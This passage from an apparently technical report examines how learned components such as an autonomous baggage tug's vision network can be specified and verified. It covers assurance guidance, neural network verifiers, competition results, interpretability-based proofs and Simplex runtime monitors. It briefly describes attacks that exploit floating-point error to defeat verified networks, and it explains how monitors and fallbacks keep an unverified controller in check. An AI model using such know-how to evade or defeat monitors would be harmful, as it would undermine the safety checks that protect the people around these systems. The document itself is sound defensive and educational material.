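The National Academies describe learned components as "specified by their training data". On this view, the specification for the tug's network is a set of photographs x₁, …, xₘ with measured distances y₁, …, yₘ, and the network must output roughly yᵢ for each xᵢ. Anyone can check this by running the network on the photographs. But a program that stores the photographs and looks up the answers would also pass, and it would be useless on the apron because the images there would be new.

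To cover new images, researchers usually take a small neighbourhood around each known image and try to prove that the network gives the right answer throughout it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, the neighbourhoods of the training images contained 0% of the test images.

One of their examples shows why. They took a handwritten 1 from the test set and found the closest training image. Changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2, probably on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network misread it as an 8. The region around the training image in which the network is always right must therefore extend less than 0.2 per pixel, and the test image was much further away. The tug's photographs have far more pixels and variety than handwritten digits, so regions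 around its training images are unlikely to cover new photographs any better. Proving robustness around test images has the same limitation, because new photographs will not be near those either.

Geng and colleagues propose a specification based on the network's internal activity. For each digit, they find neurons that are active, or inactive, for nearly all of its training images. They then prove that the network labels every input with the pattern for "1" as "1". These patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, a big improvement, but one image that fitted the pattern for "1" was really a 7. The theorem is about the label the network gives, so it can be true even when that label is wrong. If the tug's network had learned to ignore white trucks against a bright sky, images of them might fit its pattern for "clear path", and the proof could still succeed.

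Xie and colleagues use a second network to define terms such as "obstacle" inside a formal specification. This lets engineers state much richer properties, but the definition is also learned. If both networks were trained on similar photographs, they may both fail to detect the same obstacle, such as a white truck.

The data can also be wrong or incomplete. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods can prove anything interesting about a dataset, partly because it is hard to state formally what a good dataset must contain.

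### An operating domain in words and in pixels

The tug's team might describe its operating domain as "airport aprons, by day or under floodlights, on dry or wet concrete, at up to 4 m/s". People can use this description to plan tests, but a proof about the network needs a set of pixel arrays, and the description does not determine one. Deciding whether an array shows wet concrete requires interpreting the image, which is the kind of task the team trained a network to do.

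The problem is much smaller when the inputs are a few numbers. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls an operating domain simple if it consists of a few sensor readings, each with a minimum and a maximum. For a network that receives only speed and distance, the domain is a rectangle. Engineers can test the network on a fine grid of points, or try to prove a property for every point in the rectangle.

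Cofer also describes generalisation as good behaviour on inputs that lie in the operating domain but between the training points. For images, "between" can refer to the pixel values or to the scenes photographed. If one photograph shows a truck at 5 metres and another shows the same truck at 10 metres, averaging their pixel values gives a double exposure with two faint trucks, which the camera will never produce. The midpoint between the scenes is one truck at 7.5 metres. This is a good reason to measure coverage in what Cofer calls "scenario space", using parameters such as distance, weather and type of vehicle. The team can then see, for example, that it has no photographs of fuel trucks in fog. It still has to choose the parameters, and it may forget one, such as the reflections from a newly polished aircraft.

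### Specifying the whole tug

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest avoiding the problem by specifying the whole system, or at least a larger part of it that engineers can describe precisely. For the tug, the specification could be:

at all times, if the tug is moving, its distance to every obstacle is greater than Δ.

Δ is a safety margin in metres, and the formula doesn't refer to pixels. The formula also expresses what people care about much better than robustness does, because many of the network's errors are harmless. If the network outputs 40 metres for a truck that is 30 metres away, the tug has plenty of time to correct the mistake, but the tug crashes if the network gives the same output for a truck 5 metres away.

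The team can work backwards from this specification to find what the network must do. At 4 m/s the controller brakes when the estimate is 6 metres or less, so the estimate must be 6 metres or less whenever the true distance is. This is a weaker requirement than always being right, but it still has to hold for every scene the camera might capture. Seshia and colleagues have similarly derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system specification. They say that engineers can use these constraints to decide where to search for failures, but that the constraints are not a specification for the network itself. A proof about the whole tug therefore needs either an assumption about the network's errors or a design that stays safe despite them.

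### What assurance guidance asks for

Regulators and standards bodies can't wait for a full specification, so their guidance asks for evidence about the data, the training and the results.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a GSN pattern for the corresponding argument. The team starts from the hazards of the whole system and turns them into measurable requirements for the network. For the tug, one requirement might be that the distance estimate exceeds 6 metres in at most 1 in 10,000 images of an obstacle closer than 6 metres. The team also has to justify that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to verify the network with data its developers have not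 seen.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Under its March 2024 guidance, the aircraft system still has ordinary requirements, but for the learned component EASA wants evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The manufacturer defines an operating domain for the system and a more detailed one for the learned component, then uses the detailed one to guide data collection.

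According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives include checks on data quality, tests on independent data and a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. Such a bound is probabilistic. If the tug's network makes no dangerous error on 10,000 test images, the formula from the brake tests gives 95% confidence that it makes fewer than about 3 per 10,000 images. At five images a second, that could still mean one dangerous error every 11 minutes on average. The formula also assumes independent tests. Half an hour of video contains about 9,000 images at that rate, but most are nearly identical to the one before, so they count as far fewer tests.

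Some of the usual software checks are also useless for learned components. Engineers measure which parts of ordinary code their tests have exercised, and unexercised code may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a single input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

EASA has therefore limited what it will accept at first. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. The 2024 guidance excludes learned components at levels A and B. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed new issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still warned that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system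 behaves.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, up to level C. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples to follow in June 2027. The committee treats safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, so a network will count as "correct" under this standard if it meets its targets, which is a much weaker claim than a proof for every input.

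The National Academies' list of research gaps suggests that engineers don't yet know how to produce much of this evidence. They need better tools for specifying what data a component requires and for collecting it. They also need practical ways to detect shortcuts, such as recognising trucks by their flashing beacons, which makes a network miss a truck whose beacon is broken. According to the report, methods for evaluating a whole system in its real surroundings are even less developed than those for evaluating a network alone. The report also raises the question of whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set. The tug's team had the same difficulty with its hazard list.

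## What can be proved about a neural network

Nobody can write down the correct output of the tug's vision network for every image. Engineers can state narrower properties of a network, though, and software can prove some of them for every input in a given range. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Most networks that verification tools handle alternate between two steps. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights (also called parameters) set during training. Each sum then goes through a unit called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

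ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

### Robustness, bounds and monotonicity

Suppose the tug's manufacturer adds a second, much smaller network that predicts the stopping distance from the tug's speed and load. The properties that researchers most often try to prove about networks are:

- Local robustness, here for a network that sorts its inputs into classes: if it gives each class j a score fⱼ and assigns a known input x₀ to class c, then f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other class j and every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each input.
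- Input-output bounds: if l ≤ x ≤ u, then a ≤ f(x) ≤ b. For example, at speeds up to 4 m/s and loads up to 3 tonnes, the predicted stopping distance is between 0 and 10 metres.
- Monotonicity: if x and x′ differ only in input i, and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). For example, a heavier load never shortens the predicted stopping distance.

A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition on x but whose output violates the condition on f(x). If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

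### Splitting units into cases

A ReLU has two cases. If x ≥ 0 its output is x, and if x ≤ 0 its output is 0. Once a verifier has picked a case for every unit, the whole network is a set of linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can determine whether they have a solution. The method is:

1. Write down the input range, the linear layers and the opposite of the property.
2. Pick a case for each ReLU and add the matching equation and inequality.
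3. Check whether all of these can be true together. If so, the solution is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, try the next combination of cases. If none has a solution, the property holds.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two identical units, r₁ = ReLU(x) and r₂ = ReLU(x). Its output is y = r₁ − r₂, which is always 0. To prove that y < 0.1, the verifier adds the constraint y ≥ 0.1 and looks for a solution. If both units are in the case x ≥ 0, then r₁ = r₂ = x, so y = 0. If both are in the case x ≤ 0, then r₁ = r₂ = 0, and y is again 0. If they are in different cases, x must be 0, and so is y. No case satisfies y ≥ 0.1, so the property is true.

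A network with n ReLU units can have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier can often avoid checking most of them. Their program first ignores the ReLU equations and solves the rest. It then repairs the units whose equations are violated, one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when repeated repairs fail. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time on the hardest networks.

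The Reluplex paper tested its method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's 45 networks replace a table of advice that takes up gigabytes of memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system follows the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties it checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. Proving this is much more useful than proving robustness because it is about the network's job. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

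### Propagating bounds through the layers

Checking cases one by one is too slow for large networks. A faster approach calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, starting from the range of the inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the rule for a linear layer. The largest possible value of a weighted sum is found by using the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The smallest is found by doing the reverse. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

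In the example with two identical units, x is in [0, 1], so r₁ and r₂ are also in [0, 1]. The calculation therefore bounds r₁ − r₂ between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The interval [−1, 1] contains the true answer, 0, but is too wide to prove that y < 0.1, because the calculation does not account for both units depending on the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes". They can prevent the verifier from proving a true property, but they never make it prove a false one.

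One remedy is to keep track of the shared input with a zonotope, which represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x = 0.5 + 0.5ν, where ν is the unknown. Since x is never negative, both units also output 0.5 + 0.5ν, and their difference is exactly 0. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses zonotopes as a starting point.

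Another way to tighten the bounds is to split the input range. Intervals give y between −0.5 and 0.5 on each of [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. With n equal pieces they give −1/n to 1/n, so 11 pieces are enough to prove that y < 0.1. This works for a network with a few inputs, but a photograph has too many pixels to split the range of every one.

The calculation is harder if x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, because the ReLU now has a bend inside the range. A method called CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. For x in [l, u], with l < 0 < u,

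λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. In our example the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λx. With λ = 0, this only shows that y ≤ 1. With λ = ½, the x terms cancel and y ≤ ½. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, but in this example no slope gives a bound below ½.

The verifier can then branch, treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, as in the first method, and calculating new bounds for each. In the first branch both units output x, and in the second both output 0, so the bound is exactly 0 in both. This combination is called branch and bound. It splits a unit only where the bounds are too loose, and keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

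Loose bounds get much looser as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with intervals for some of the inner units, so that two GPUs could share the work. The final bounds hardly changed in a network labelled 256×2, but they were off by up to 792 in a 256×6 network.

### The results of VNN-COMP 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results from July. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of those it solved and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

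Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Networks that manage databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
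| Image classifiers under tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. But on 50 new problems that test whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, four tools found counterexamples to all of them.

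The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly, and their designers had removed the easy ones. The success rates therefore depend heavily on the choice of problems.

The properties can also be very narrow. The problems about camera movements involve distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. At 4 m/s, the tug travels that far in 2.5 microseconds, so its team would need an enormous number of such theorems to cover a single approach to a truck.

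Another set of 21 problems is closer to what the tug needs. It joins two networks, one that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance and one that estimates the distance from that image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. Each proof covers a range of generated images, but nobody has proved that the generator produces every image a real camera might take.

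Training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove also lowers its accuracy. One such network classifies 57.2% of the unaltered test images in the CIFAR-10 collection correctly, and for 35.5% of the images it is both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel. For changes of up to 2 levels, similar training gives 83.5% and 66.0%. Mangal's *Research Statement* describes combining high accuracy with proved robustness as a problem still unsolved after years of intensive work. For a network that has to detect trucks, the harm from a large loss of accuracy would probably outweigh the benefit of the proof.

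### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify because of a step called attention. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. The graph of their product is a curved surface, which a verifier has to enclose between flat surfaces.

If q and k are both between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. An earlier method always used the same one of these planes. That is a poor choice when q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, because the product is 0.18 but the first plane only shows that it is at most 0.9. The smaller of the two planes is a much better bound, but it has a fold in it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get round this by writing the fold as a ReLU:

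min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

They can then enclose the ReLU between straight lines as before and search for the best slopes. They tested the method on 1,400 problems with 10 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT. The bounds were tighter for most problems. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also adjust the bounds to each problem. They proved robustness in many cases where existing methods failed.

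These are real advances, but Liu and colleagues still describe the field as at "a very early stage". The property they study is that the answer stays the same when the numbers representing some of the words change slightly. It covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers are close enough to the original word's, and it doesn't cover a sentence with an extra word.

Some proofs about language apply to only a small part of the system. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each problem is to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence's rephrasings. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. The proofs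 don't cover the language model, so it could turn a new rephrasing into numbers outside the box.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose approximating a language model by a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states, for which good analysis methods exist. They explain that testing can't establish what a language model does on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model might have to try them all.

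The construction applies to a one-layer transformer and uses a table with a row for every sequence up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, sequences of just two tokens would require 2.5 billion rows. The formula in the published proof also mistakenly divides by the same sum twice. This error is easy to fix, but a proof assistant would have rejected the proof.

Deployed language models are far larger than the networks in these experiments. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB on one GPU to calculate bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each, but they found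 that branch and bound used most of its memory on the adjustable slopes for each unit. More hardware will help, but the larger problem is deciding what to prove about a model that answers questions on any subject.

### Why a verified network can still fail

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round. Suppose part of a network calculates (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 for x between 0 and 1. With real numbers, the answer is x. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the answer is always 0, because the next number the computer can store after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could correctly prove that the output is x even though the running network outputs 0.

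Trained networks rarely have such large weights, but rounding errors also matter when two scores are nearly equal. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), searched for images on which this happens. They found inputs that changed a network's answer within a range where a complete verifier had reported it to be robust. They also constructed networks for which a verifier based on bounds gave wrong results. A manufacturer that buys a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore worry about deliberate attacks as well as accidental errors.

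The order of the calculations also matters, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor and get a slightly different sum. VNN-COMP's organisers faced this problem when checking counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly report a proof while another got credit for a counterexample to the same property. In 2026 they required inputs to stay exactly within the limits and recalculated every output with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but can't settle the closest cases, because the reference software also rounds.

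Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change a predicted stopping distance by at most 0.01 metres, a proof that the exact prediction stays below 9.99 metres guarantees that the computed one stays below 10 metres. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error of the actual chip and software, which would be a separate claim in a safety case, with its own evidence.

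Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94. False proofs are particularly hard to catch, because the organisers can reject a proof only if they have a counterexample. ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method, but it also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so this result needs an independent check.

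A correct proof about one network can also fail to cover a system that combines several. Mangal describes a popular design that tries networks in order and uses the first one that a verifier can prove robust at the current input. Suppose network A is provably robust at a photograph x and outputs "blocked". At a nearby photograph x′, A still outputs "blocked", but the verifier may fail to prove it robust there. The system then tries network B, which may be provably robust at x′ and output "clear". The combined system would give different answers for two nearby photographs, even though both proofs are correct.

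### Checkable certificates and Vehicle

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can check a proof only if the verifier produces a certificate that a smaller, simpler program can examine.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the units into cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the remaining equations and inequalities into an obvious contradiction. In our example, when x ≥ 0, the constraints are r₁ = x, r₂ = x, y = r₁ − r₂ and y ≥ 0.1. Combining them gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the tree covers every case.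 On ACAS Xu, the method produced certificates in almost all cases with little extra work.

The checker can also have bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in the proof assistant Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. The verifier then doesn't need to be trusted, just as users of a proof assistant don't need to trust the programs that search for proofs. We still have to assume that the running network computes the same results as the exact formulas. Certificates are not yet standard, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them at VNN-COMP as a long-term goal.

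A safety case usually needs a result about a network as one step in a larger argument, such as a proof about the vehicle that contains the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues designed the language Vehicle for such arguments. Engineers state a property in terms of the real problem, for example speeds in metres per second, even if the network receives speeds rescaled to numbers between 0 and 1. Vehicle translates the property into queries for a verifier such as Marabou. It can also translate the property into a training penalty that makes the network more likely to satisfy it.

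If the verifier succeeds, Vehicle exports the property to the proof assistant Agda, where engineers can use it in proofs about the whole system. In the developers' example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The verifier establishes a limit on the steering output, and a proof in Agda uses that limit to show that the car in the model never leaves the road. Vehicle also records a hash of the network file to detect retraining.

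Agda, though, accepts the property of the network as an assumption without checking the verifier's work, so the verifier and Vehicle's translation are both part of the trusted base. Adding a certificate and a verified checker would leave much less to trust.

### Proving accuracy by understanding the network

Most of these methods treat a network as a mass of numbers and check a small region of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour, and it aims to describe the algorithm the network has learned.

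"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every input and count the correct answers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Every extra number multiplies the total by 64, so checking every input soon becomes impossible.

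A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the network works. The transformers give most attention to the largest number in the list and then copy it to the output. The proof can therefore check how much more attention the larger number in each pair gets, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and bound how much the other numbers can interfere with the copying. The answer is correct for every list where this attention gap outweighs the worst possible interference. The proof counts all other lists as errors, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

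Gross and colleagues compared 102 proofs of lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations of the network guaranteed a higher accuracy. This makes the proofs useful for testing explanations, because a plausible explanation that omits something important will lead to a weak bound.

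The main obstacle was noise, meaning the many small irregularities in trained weights that are not part of the algorithm. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which none of them cancel. These worst-case errors add up from one step to the next, and in a large model they could easily make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research had looked convincing but gave no useful guarantee. However, the time saving is modest, and the task, like finding the largest number, is simple in that every input has a known right answer.

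Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looks for proofs about parts of a transformer instead of the whole. Researchers often claim that a group of connections, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour, and support this with examples. Somani turns such claims into questions for an automatic solver, such as whether the circuit chooses between certain output tokens exactly as a proposed explanation predicts, or whether a given connection is necessary. The answers hold for every input in a finite set chosen in advance, so a circuit that passes could still behave differently on a prompt outside that set.

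## Proving a system safe around an unproved component

Proofs about neural networks cover narrow properties, and nobody can state the property of the tug's vision network that matters most. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving that the tug stays safe whatever the network outputs, which requires no specification of the network.

Suppose for now that the tug also has the laser scanner from the two-channel design, and that the scanner's distance readings are reliable. Several times a second, the network proposes a speed and a steering angle, and a short verified program decides whether the tug uses them.

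### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. They first used it to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep learning, describes three components:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as the tug's network
- a simple safe controller, or fallback, such as a program that applies the brakes
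- a runtime monitor, which decides which of the two controls the system

Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the fallback, and an isolating kernel such as seL4 can stop the network from altering either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't need to do the same job as the main controller. For example, the fallback for a baggage tug can brake without delivering the baggage. The main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps pilots from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

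The safety proof is short. Call a state recoverable if the fallback can prevent an accident from there. The monitor accepts a command only if the system will stay in recoverable states until the next check. Then:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the monitor accepts a command, the system is still in a recoverable state at the next check.
3. If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over in a recoverable state and keeps the system safe.
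4. So the system is safe at every step, however the network chose its commands.

The argument needs a fallback that works from ordinary states. Braking usually works for a tug, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that if nobody can verify the fallback in advance, checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

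The system also needs a way to return control to the network after the fallback takes over. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently, so a single false alarm would end the tug's shift. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for switching back and a way to retrain the network after it proposes something unsafe.

### The braking rule as a switching rule

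Take a faster tug that travels at v = 5 m/s, has a reaction time of T = 0.4 s and brakes at b = 2.5 m/s². Following the earlier braking rule, the monitor lets the network's command through only if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d > vT + v²/(2b).

The right-hand side is 2 m + 5 m = 7 m. The tug is in a recoverable state if the obstacle is more than 5 metres away, and the other 2 metres are the distance the tug may travel before the monitor can act again.

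Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more general rule with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. If the robot may accelerate at up to A during the delay, the rule becomes

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

With A = 0 this is the tug's rule. The theorem holds for all positive values of b and T, and for motion along circular arcs, so it covers bends. (To simplify the proof, d is the larger of the obstacle's distances along two perpendicular axes.)

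Another of their theorems deals with obstacles the robot can't see. It requires the robot to be able to stop within the area that was in view when it chose its path. A tug that met this requirement would slow down before a corner. But the model defines the view only by an angle, so the model doesn't include walls or parked aircraft that block the view.

A version for moving obstacles adds the distance an obstacle could cover before the robot stops. It guarantees only that the robot is stationary in any collision. The robot could stop where an approaching vehicle can't avoid it, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stricter rule that leaves other vehicles room to brake.

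### Wet concrete and wrong readings

On a wet apron the brakes might manage only 1.5 m/s². The tug then needs 2 m + 8.3 m, or about 10.3 metres, to stop. Suppose the monitor still uses the 7-metre rule and a truck is 7.5 metres ahead. The monitor accepts the network's command, the tug coasts for 2 metres before braking, and it hits the truck at about 2.9 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because it assumes a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s².

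A sensor error has a similar effect. If the scanner can overestimate the distance by 1 metre, the truck may be only 6.5 metres away when the scanner reads 7.5. The tug then hits it at about 1.6 m/s, even on dry concrete. Mitsch and colleagues proved that adding the largest possible error to the required distance restores the guarantee. They also proved a rule for weakened brakes, which multiplies b by the worst-case fraction of braking power that remains. For the wet apron that fraction is 0.6.

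| Conditions at 5 m/s | Distance reading must exceed |
|---|---|
| Dry, exact readings | 7.0 m |
| Dry, tug may accelerate at 1 m/s² | 7.9 m |
| Dry, readings up to 1 m too high | 8.0 m |
| Dry, obstacle may approach at 1 m/s | 9.4 m |
| Wet, exact readings | 10.3 m |
| Wet, readings up to 1 m too high | 11.3 m |

The team could use the wet rule all year, but the tug would then brake unnecessarily early on dry days. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a less wasteful approach, in which engineers prove the rule once for unknown parameters within bounds and the system tightens those bounds as it learns more. The tug could start each shift assuming braking at 1.5 m/s² and raise the figure after measuring a few gentle stops. The proof covers any correct bound, but a bound measured on a dry stretch would be wrong if the tug then met a truck parked in a puddle.

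### Generating a monitor from a proof

A programmer who writes the monitor by hand may introduce a mistake that the proof about the rule doesn't cover. Checking the obvious condition, d > 0, would also be useless, because the monitor would raise the alarm only when the tug touches the truck. As Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, a physical system can't go back in time and try something else.

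Their method, ModelPlex, derives the monitor from the verified model and proves that it is correct. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a simple example. A car at position p sets its own velocity, and p must stay positive. If v⁺ is the velocity that the controller has just chosen, the central condition is

p + Tv⁺ > 0.

The monitor needs only the numbers before and after the controller runs, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

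ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor, which *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls controller monitors and model monitors. A controller monitor checks the network's decision, and a model monitor checks whether the vehicle has moved as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the fallback can always recover from a bad decision, because it replaces the command before the command takes effect. When the model is wrong, their guarantee holds only if the fallback steps in at the moment the deviation begins, but a monitor can't detect a deviation until the deviation has had a physical effect. A model monitor could reveal that the apron is slippery, but perhaps only after the tug has started to skid.

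In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) carried this approach through to machine code. They proved that a robot following a planned series of waypoints stays close to the path and obeys the speed limit near each waypoint. They also proved that it can always reach the next waypoint, which rules out a robot that is safe only because it never moves. The safety proof needed 279 manual steps and the reachability proof 589. A tool called VeriPhy then generated the monitor and proved its machine code correct.

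They tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than their model's. The table shows the results for the controller with the fewest errors overall.

| Track | Average speed | Decisions that failed the check | Checks in which the physics differed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |

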